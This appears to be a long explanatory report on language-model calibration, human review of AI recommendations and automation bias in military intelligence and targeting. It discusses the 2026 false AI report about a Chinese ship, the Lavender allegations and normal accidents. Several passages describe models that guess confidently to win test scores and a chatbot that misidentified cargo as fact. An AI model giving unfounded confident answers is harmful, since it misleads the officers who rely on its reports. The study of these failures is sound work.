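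The problem matters to military staffs because they now use language models to help them read and write. US Marines on a deployment to the Philippines, India and Indonesia used them to translate and summarise foreign news, according to OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*. Maven includes a language model, and the Air Force has tested software that drafts whole plans. An analyst who doubts the label on a vehicle can look at the picture, but checking a summary of 1,000 foreign articles means reading many of them, which is the work the model was meant to save.

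### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The most direct sign of confidence is the probability that the model gives each token as it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × ...

The probability a language model gives an answer measures how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the claim is. Suppose an analyst asks what is in a container. The model gives "centrifuge parts" a probability of 30 percent, and gives "water pumps", "pumps for water" and "pumping equipment" 20 percent each. "Centrifuge parts" is the most probable single answer, although the model has put twice as much total probability on pumps.

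Researchers can avoid this by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading the probability of the reply. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of models that anyone can download, averages the result over both orders of the two lettered replies so that a preference for one letter isn't mistaken for confidence. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of its answer can also be misleading. After three paragraphs concluding that the cargo is pumps, the next token is almost certain to be "pumps", whether or not the reasoning was sound.

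A user can also ask the chatbot how sure it is, but the reply is more generated text and need not match the probabilities inside the model. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions, had models state their confidence with each answer. The models of early 2025 got fewer than 15 percent of the questions right, and their calibration errors, which measure the gap between confidence and accuracy, all exceeded 70 percentage points. Some of the official answers were wrong, but far too few to explain so large a gap. The method can work better on easier questions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that chatbots' stated confidence was usually closer to their accuracy than their token probabilities were.

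The third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning, so that "water pumps" and "pumping equipment" count as one. They then calculate how widely the answers are spread:

entropy = −sum over all meanings of (share of answers) × ln(share of answers)

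If all ten answers mean "pumps", the entropy is 0. If six mean "pumps", three "centrifuge parts" and one "valves", it is 0.90, and if all ten differ it is 2.30. High entropy is a good reason to distrust the answer, but low entropy is a weaker reason to trust it, because a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it all ten times. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same point that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing. Repeating the question also multiplies the computation needed, and agreement is harder to judge among ten operational plans than among ten short answers.

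### Early evidence of self-knowledge

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from Anthropic, reported encouraging results for models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the probabilities the largest models gave their answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. These models could also judge whether their own proposed answers were correct, and did so better after seeing several of their other attempts at the same question.

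The researchers then trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before giving one. The predictions were good on questions like those in the training set. On new kinds of questions they were still informative, but the percentages were less accurate. Replacing one of the answer options with "none of the above" also reduced accuracy and calibration. This is a concern for intelligence work, where the right answer is often not among the obvious ones.

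Later training can worsen calibration. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the model's calibration error on part of a large multiple-choice exam rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after the training that turned it into an assistant. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests one cause is that this training often relies on people's ratings of answers, and raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

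### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains in two steps why models produce plausible falsehoods. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Unlike spelling, some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern. If a particular birthday wasn't in the training text, the model can't distinguish the right date from 364 wrong ones, so any date it gives will probably be wrong.

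The size of the problem depends on how many such facts are rare. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts seen only once is a good guide to how many the data missed altogether. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already proved a lower limit of this type for models that predict text well, even under ideal conditions. The cargo of one ship on one voyage is as arbitrary as a birthday, and less likely to be in the training data.

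But a model can avoid the error by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. The second step of the argument explains why later training doesn't teach models to do this reliably. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so a developer who wants a high score has an incentive to build a model that always guesses.

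Kalai and colleagues would change the scoring of the main tests. The test would state a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then earns, on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs 3 points:

| Chance that the guess is right | Average points for guessing, usual scoring | Average points for guessing, 3-point penalty | Points for "I don't know" |
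|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

A unit sorting through tips might set the confidence threshold at 30 percent, since a false lead wastes only an hour. For a decision to board another country's ship, it might set the threshold at 99 percent, where one wrong answer cancels out 99 right ones.

OpenAI published a comparison alongside the paper that shows how much the usual scoring can hide. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini was right 24 percent of the time, wrong 75 percent and abstained on 1 percent. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22 percent of the time, wrong 26 percent and abstained on 52 percent. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, it scores −201 over 100 questions and the newer model scores −56. The newer model was still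 wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. The questions were designed to be hard, but this is a poor record for a model that could decline to answer.

### Can models learn when to abstain?

Better incentives only help a model that can estimate *p*, its chance of being right. Research in 2026 has been testing this weak point in treating hallucination as a scoring problem. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, from November, gives open models the scoring rule in the prompt. For example, a model is told to abstain when its chance of being right is below 75 percent, and that abstaining earns 0.75 points. The title implies that a model may abstain under such a rule without following the threshold.

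A language model's overall abstention rate can look suitably cautious even if the model declines the wrong questions. The rate doesn't show which questions it declined, just as an operator's acceptance rate doesn't show which plans the operator accepted.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026) examines why models answer when they should abstain. Across ten small open models, the rate of this false commitment ranged from 13 percent for a Qwen model to 43 percent for a Gemma model. Larger models were not always more cautious, as Ministral's 14-billion-parameter model had a rate of 38 percent, compared with 25 percent for its 3-billion-parameter one.

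The researchers also intervened inside the models. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising the strength of the intervention from 1 to 3 reduced the rate of false commitment from 38 to 15 percent. At a strength of 100, the rate returned to 38 percent. The smallest Gemma model hardly improved between strengths 1 and 3. The Qwen result suggests that some models contain information that could make them abstain more often but don't use it. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages don't apply to the chatbots a headquarters is likely to use.

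These error rates depend on how the testers mark answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that automatic marking can reject a correct answer because its wording isn't on the list of accepted answers. A model may therefore be somewhat more accurate than its score suggests.

A model that answers when it shouldn't might still correct itself on a second look. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in either a user's message or the model's own earlier output. Models often corrected an error in the user's text but left the same error in their own. Tsui put this "blind spot" at 64.5 percent on average across 14 models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent, so the models were able to find the mistake but often didn't check for it unprompted. Models trained with rewards for correct final results corrected themselves more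 readily, and most leading models are now trained this way. However, a second look by the same model adds no new information about a ship, so if the first answer relied on a misleading document, the second may too.

### Right once, or right every time

Easy questions are in some ways a more revealing test than hard ones, because a user has little reason to doubt the answers. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposed finding the hardest set of questions on which a model makes no mistakes. The researchers first had to clean up the tests, since faulty questions would make a perfect score impossible.

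A model can score well on a single try and still be unreliable. Suppose a model gets 97 percent of a set of easy questions right on one try. When it answers many slightly reworded versions of each question, it gets every version right for only 86 percent of the questions.

A user normally sees one answer, so the first figure measures how often that user will be satisfied. The second measures how often the satisfaction depends on luck. On the other 14 questions in every 100, the model must be right about 79 percent of the time to reach 97 percent overall. The user cannot tell from a single answer which group the question belongs to. Two officers who ask the same model the same question in slightly different words may get different answers, and each may act on the one they got.

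Asking a model the same question again in different words is therefore worthwhile. If the attempts on those 14 questions were independent, the second answer would contradict the first on about 5 questions in 100 and would expose almost four-fifths of the first attempt's errors. The real gain would be smaller because a model gets some questions wrong every time.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording the questions in a popular exam lowered six models' accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. At least 13.8 percent of the exam's questions had leaked into training data. Such leaks may also make calibration measured on a public exam look better than it is, whereas a question about last week's shipping has no published answer for a model to have memorized.

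### What readers infer from fluent text

A model's answers can mislead readers even when its internal confidence is accurate. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) had people read a model's answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, taken from its token probabilities.

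People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its ordinary explanations. They also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A Defense One (2026) article on military analysts cites a related Princeton paper, which found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives those users false confidence.

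The researchers then changed the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that they expressed doubt when that confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed. The experiment is good evidence for making this change, which is easy to do. But the explanations would then reflect the model's confidence even when it is mistaken. A model that was wrongly certain about centrifuge parts would now state that certainty explicitly.

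The problem is worse in intelligence reports because their terms for probability have fixed meanings. Under the American intelligence agencies' writing standards, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. A language model trained on many such reports can put "likely" in the right place in a sentence without estimating the probability, and the officer who receives the report sees the same word a trained analyst would use to express a judgement.

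### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing anonymous sources.

Four sources said the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. According to CNN's story, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more closely at the report just before the operation and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation. One source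 called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and concluded that the ship was carrying the components. The analyst then used AI to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, adds that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

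CNN couldn't establish what the ship was actually carrying. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) notes that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one built for the government. A defence official told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

The public accounts also leave out the details that would show where the team failed. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that outsiders do not know exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how the error was found. CNN's sources say officials "dug deeper", but not why. A routine check, a sceptical officer or a contradictory report from another source could have prompted them. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with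 the discovery, which conflicts with CNN's wording and is probably a misreading of it.

At least three explanations fit the public information, and they call for different remedies. The chatbot may have contradicted its own documents, for instance by turning pumps on the manifest into centrifuge parts, which anyone who opened the manifest could have caught. It may instead have summarised its documents correctly when one of them was wrong or ambiguous. Asking again could then have produced the same answer each time. Or the chatbot may have expressed doubt that was lost when the analyst had AI rewrite the answer as a report. A better-calibrated model would not have helped in that case, because the fault was in the rewriting.

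Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence. That may be right, but the reporting doesn't establish it, since nobody has said what other evidence the analyst had. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the sources.

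Such cargo is rare, so any report of it calls for extra care, even when the tool is good. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 ships that analysts ask about carry nuclear components, and that a chatbot classifies 97 percent of ships correctly, whatever they carry. It flags 97 of the 100 ships that carry the components and 297 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about a quarter of its alarms are correct. An officer who knows that the tool is "97 percent accurate" could easily mistake that figure for the chance that a flagged ship carries nuclear components.

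The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also want to know whether other significant failures in AI-assisted targeting have gone undisclosed.

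## Can the person catch the machine's mistakes?

People catch some of a machine's mistakes, but they often miss so many that their approval doesn't make a recommendation safe to act on. They do best when they can see the evidence themselves and worst when they have little besides the machine's answer. They also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because a machine gave it.

### What a review removes

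Suppose that software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 40 of the wrong ones, but also rejects 5 percent of the 900 sound ones:

| | Sound targets | Wrong targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| Rejected | 45 | 40 | 85 |

Of the 915 approved targets, 60 are wrong, or about 6.6 percent. Without the review, 10 percent would have been wrong, so the reviewer has reduced the chance that an approved target is wrong by about a third.

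The overall rejection rate is misleading here, as the acceptance rate was for the two operators who each accepted 80 plans. The reviewer rejects 8.5 percent of the recommendations, close to the software's 10 percent error rate, but more than half of the rejected targets were sound. Counting both the wrong targets approved and the sound ones rejected, the reviewer makes 105 wrong decisions, five more than there would be without a review. The review is still worthwhile if striking a wrong target is clearly worse than passing up a sound one, as it is when the wrong target is a family home.

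Better software makes the review look less useful. If only 10 of the 1,000 targets were wrong and the reviewer worked as before, the review would catch 4 errors and reject about 50 sound targets. A commander might then reasonably ask the reviewer to object less often, which would let more errors through.

### Why errors get past people

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt, such as a box that labels a farm truck as a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something, such as a real launcher, because the software didn't flag it. A person who reviews only the software's list can't catch a launcher that the software left out.

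Attention also falls when the machine rarely makes mistakes. A reviewer who has just approved 200 sound targets in a row has learned that checking closely doesn't change the decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make significantly more errors from over-relying on automation when it is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies.

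Tiredness can make this worse without the reviewer noticing. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats. Tired participants who had automatic cues detected as many threats as before but became more confident in their false alarms, so their confidence was a poorer guide to which alarms needed a second look.

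Loss of skill is a slower problem. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand rather than eliminate the problems with its human operators. The usual approach left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which need the most skill, but an operator who no longer does the routine work gets little practice. The operator also loses context. An analyst who searches images of the same valley every day knows that a certain barn always has a truck beside it, but an analyst who only confirms the machine's boxes would not.

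People can also learn the machine's mistakes. In one of the three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors just as often after the researchers took it away. If analysts learn from the software what a launcher looks like, they will tend to be wrong on the same images as the software.

Time pressure limits which errors a reviewer can catch, as well as how many. In 20 seconds, an analyst can look at a picture but can't call the unit that reported the vehicle or open the original documents. In the Chinese ship case, officials discovered the false report only when they looked more closely.

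### Tests on security tasks

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how experience with AI affects reliance on it. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft's wings and tail, and had to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

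Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

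If that explanation is right, a short introduction to AI could make soldiers rely on it more, and only longer training would make them rely on it less. But the experiment compared different people and didn't follow the same people as they learned. The high-knowledge end of the curve also depends on only 25 participants, who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. A better measure of error-catching is the share of improvements among changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, that share was about half for those with little AI background and nearly 70 percent for those with the most. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped them judge when to follow the advice.

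People relied on advice far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first of two experiments, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images for less than a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot, which had told them that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random.

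Participants' first answers were right 72 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54 percent, barely better than chance. They did show some judgment, since reversing right and wrong answers equally often would have lowered their accuracy to about 46 percent. Those who kept their answer had also been more confident in it initially. But participants could no longer see the symbol, so they couldn't check the robot's claim against it.

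Professionals can do badly even with the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
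|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. The review warns against applying the percentages to hospitals, because the AI was simulated. But the experiment shows that expertise alone isn't enough protection when a case requires judgment and the reader has come to trust the source.

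### Tests on military personnel

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets who received wrong advice from the AI switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, while the survey group did so 18.2 percent of the time. These estimates adjust for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

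The cadets were less prone to automation bias, but training in AI may not be the reason. In practice, they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, while members of the public got 52 percent right, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment should account for part of this difference, but a score from five practice rounds is a rough measure of skill. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove what caused the cadets' advantage.

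In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an experiment in which 81 officer cadets in Australia watched film clips as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun. The cadets had to decide whether to shoot a stranger who approached their colleagues. Some clips had labels like those an AI would add, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

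The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led the cadets to ignore them altogether. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) limits its conclusion to simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

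By ignoring the labels, the cadets avoided being misled by wrong ones but also lost the benefit of correct ones. In one set of clips, they did much worse when the stranger held a camera rather than a rifle. If the published estimates are read as an ordinary logistic model, they imply that cadets viewing the clearer footage decided correctly about 93 percent of the time with the rifle and 29 percent with the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of the simulated shootings of strangers holding cameras.

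The largest military test is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

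This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers defer to software more readily than to people. It is weaker evidence on whether they catch errors, because the reported results compare approvals by source. Someone who approved 80 percent of strikes based on human intelligence and 70 percent of those based on software would show a bias against the software, but might still approve most of the wrong targets from both.

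Another experiment suggests that advice can sway cadets whether it comes from a robot or a human. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months. The cadets then had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. After advice to minimise total deaths, 49 percent of those with a robot and 48 percent of those with a human changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again. The dilemma had no right answer, so the experiment doesn't measure whether people catch errors, but it shows how easily a recommendation can change a decision people have already made.

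Research on more senior officers has mostly measured attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it had a non-lethal purpose, high precision, some human control and international oversight. These are sensible reasons to adopt a system, but an officer can't use them to judge whether a particular recommendation is right.

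The results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks gave people different chances to check the machine's answer. The West Point cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide, and the Australians could see what the stranger was holding. Holbrook's participants had only a memory to check against, and the radiologists could see the image but needed judgment to interpret it. Confirming a box around a tank in a clear photograph is like the first two tasks. Deciding from phone records whether a man belongs to an armed group is more like the last two, and the risk of following the machine when it is wrong is probably much higher there.

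### Rejecting sound advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment even when the machine is more reliable. One example is a pilot in a DARPA cockpit test who switched off an AI assistant, convinced that it would endanger the aircraft. Because the assistant never acted, the pilot did not find out whether the fear was justified.

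Rejecting a machine's correct output can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. A rule of distrusting the machine when in doubt would have made this error more likely.

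It is hard to say how common aversion is. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected sound advice from the AI in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures probably overstate distrust. The cadet figure covers 516 trials, and the advice should have been right in about half of them. If all 229 rejections were real, cadets refused sound advice almost nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

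### Lavender

The best-known allegation of careless review concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, citing several intelligence sources, reported that Lavender marked people as suspected militants to be killed (Fortune, 2024). *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) puts the number of potential targets at 37,000.

According to the report excerpted by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why the system had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The sources knew that the system made errors in about 10 percent of cases and sometimes marked people with little or no connection to an armed group.

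The Israeli military disputes this account. The Conversation quotes the military's reply that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Nover reports that the military also told CNN it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the military "outright" rejects the claim that its AI tools are part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. They think the way the military used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

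The first reply describes what analysts are required to do, whereas the source described what they did, so both could be accurate. The most useful evidence would be how many of Lavender's recommendations the analysts rejected, and why, but the public accounts don't seem to include it.

If the source's account is right, spending longer on the same check would have helped little. Confirming that a target is male catches a woman the system marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to an armed group. If the 10 percent rate applied to all 37,000 people, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700, and most of them could have passed this check.

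Automation bias may also be the wrong diagnosis. A reviewer who follows orders to check only one fact isn't trusting the machine too much. The commanders have decided how much error to accept, and changing the display or the reviewer's training wouldn't alter that decision. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* raises the related concern that nothing indicated a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

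### Do the remedies work?

The times below are illustrative. They assume 1,000 recommendations, two minutes for an ordinary review and five minutes to do the same job without the machine.

| Remedy | Evidence of its effect | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Show the machine's confidence | No significant average gain in civilian experiments | About half an hour, at 2 seconds each |
| Explain each recommendation | No significant average gain; more willingness to follow AI in the Israeli study | About 8 hours, at 30 seconds each |
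| Have the person judge first | Didn't prevent large reversals in Holbrook's experiment | About 83 hours |
| Plant 50 test errors | Measures the catch rate; effect on alertness uncertain | Under 2 hours |
| Train reviewers | Cadets and experienced radiologists followed wrong advice less often | None during the review |
| Add a second reviewer | Would cut wrong approvals from 6.6 to 4.2 percent in the example, if independent | About 30 hours |

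Displaying a machine's confidence is easy, and trained self-assessment helped in the HRL experiment, but neither reveals the errors a machine makes with high confidence. The West Point test shows another risk, that people may be swayed by how a machine is described. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy.

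The Israeli study doesn't settle Ryseff's doubts about explanations. More detailed information removed the gap between strikes based on human intelligence and strikes based on software, but that is an improvement only if the participants had been rejecting sound recommendations. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* reports separate results for correct and incorrect AI advice to people reading X-rays. After they saw the AI's decision and a heatmap of the areas behind it, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students.

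Making people judge before they see the machine's advice gives them an opinion to defend and creates a record of when they changed it. But participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments judged first, and Holbrook's participants still deferred to the machine in most disagreements. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so judging first may still have reduced the problem. It also takes more work than any other remedy in the table, since the person does the whole job again. A unit could require it only for a random sample of decisions or for the most dangerous ones. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues, mainly on ethical grounds, for a lighter version in which the software deliberately adds friction so that the operator stops to reflect.

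Planted errors can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes in routine work as well as in tests. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 26 and 55 percent, which is precise enough to tell a weak review from a strong one. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may help keep reviewers alert. The planted errors have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, including those it reports with high confidence, or the measured catch rate will be too high. If a reviewer approves a planted target, the system has to remove it before anyone can act on it.

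Training probably helps people catch the machine's mistakes, but the evidence comes from comparing groups that also differ in other ways. Training should include practice on the task without the machine, because a reviewer who can't do the job unaided has little basis for overruling a wrong answer.

A second reviewer helps only if the first reviewer's approval doesn't influence the second. In the example, an equally skilled and independent second reviewer would catch 24 of the remaining 60 errors and reject another 43 sound targets. If the second reviewer assumed that the first had checked properly, the extra 30 hours would achieve much less.

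Slower review takes fewer people than the talk of speed suggests. At the Iran campaign's rate of about 340 targets a day, checking each for ten minutes would take 57 hours of work a day, or about seven people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing every candidate, including those commanders reject, would take more. For a fixed target, the constraint is mainly staffing. For a target about to move, extra reviewers help only if they can divide the checks and work at the same time.

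## Why do complex autonomous systems fail in unplanned ways?

A complex system can fail badly even when every fault in it is small, because the faults combine in a way nobody foresaw and the damage spreads before anyone understands it. A reviewer who checks one recommendation at a time is unlikely to predict such a failure, because each recommendation may look sound by itself.

### Normal accidents

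The sociologist Charles Perrow called failures of this kind normal accidents. They can be very rare, but Perrow claimed that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are bound to have them eventually. Parts of a complex system can affect each other in ways the designers didn't foresee, and tight coupling means that each failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, retells in detail:

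1. A seal leaked, and the moisture got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor.
2. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water couldn't get through. A repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this.
3. The reactor shut itself down, but its core was still hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam, then stuck open. Its indicator light failed too.
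4. A third of the core's water escaped through the open valve.

The operators had about 2,000 alarms to interpret and no way to tell which indicators had failed. They found the closed valve after eight minutes and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost $1 billion.

Engineers could have prevented any one of these faults, but faults can combine in too many ways to test them all. A system with 100 parts, each of which can fail in one way, has 4,950 possible pairs of faults and more than 75 million possible groups of five. Most of these combinations are harmless, and testers who try only some of them may miss the few that aren't.

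Software adds many more parts. Scharre cites estimates that even rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors in every 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which at that rate would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. An error can also stay hidden until the surroundings change. When F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, a problem that no test had revealed.

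Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, which limits its practical use. Accidents are "inevitable over a long enough time" both for a weapon that fails every year and for one that fails every thousand years, and a commander would want to know which kind they had.

### Can a good organisation prevent them?

Other researchers have studied high-reliability organisations, such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They attribute the low accident rate to how these organisations work. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, such organisations defer to expertise, work hard to learn from failures, and can centralise or decentralise authority as the situation requires. Some scholars have proposed them as a model for managing autonomous weapons.

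The two schools disagree about whether people can catch small faults before they combine. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on both. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. He regards Patriot's accidents as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but also thinks that its units fell well short of high reliability. For example, the Army moves soldiers to other jobs before they become truly proficient. He adds that constant wariness is hard to keep up, and that several high-reliability organisations had to build subcultures that often put them at odds with their parent services.

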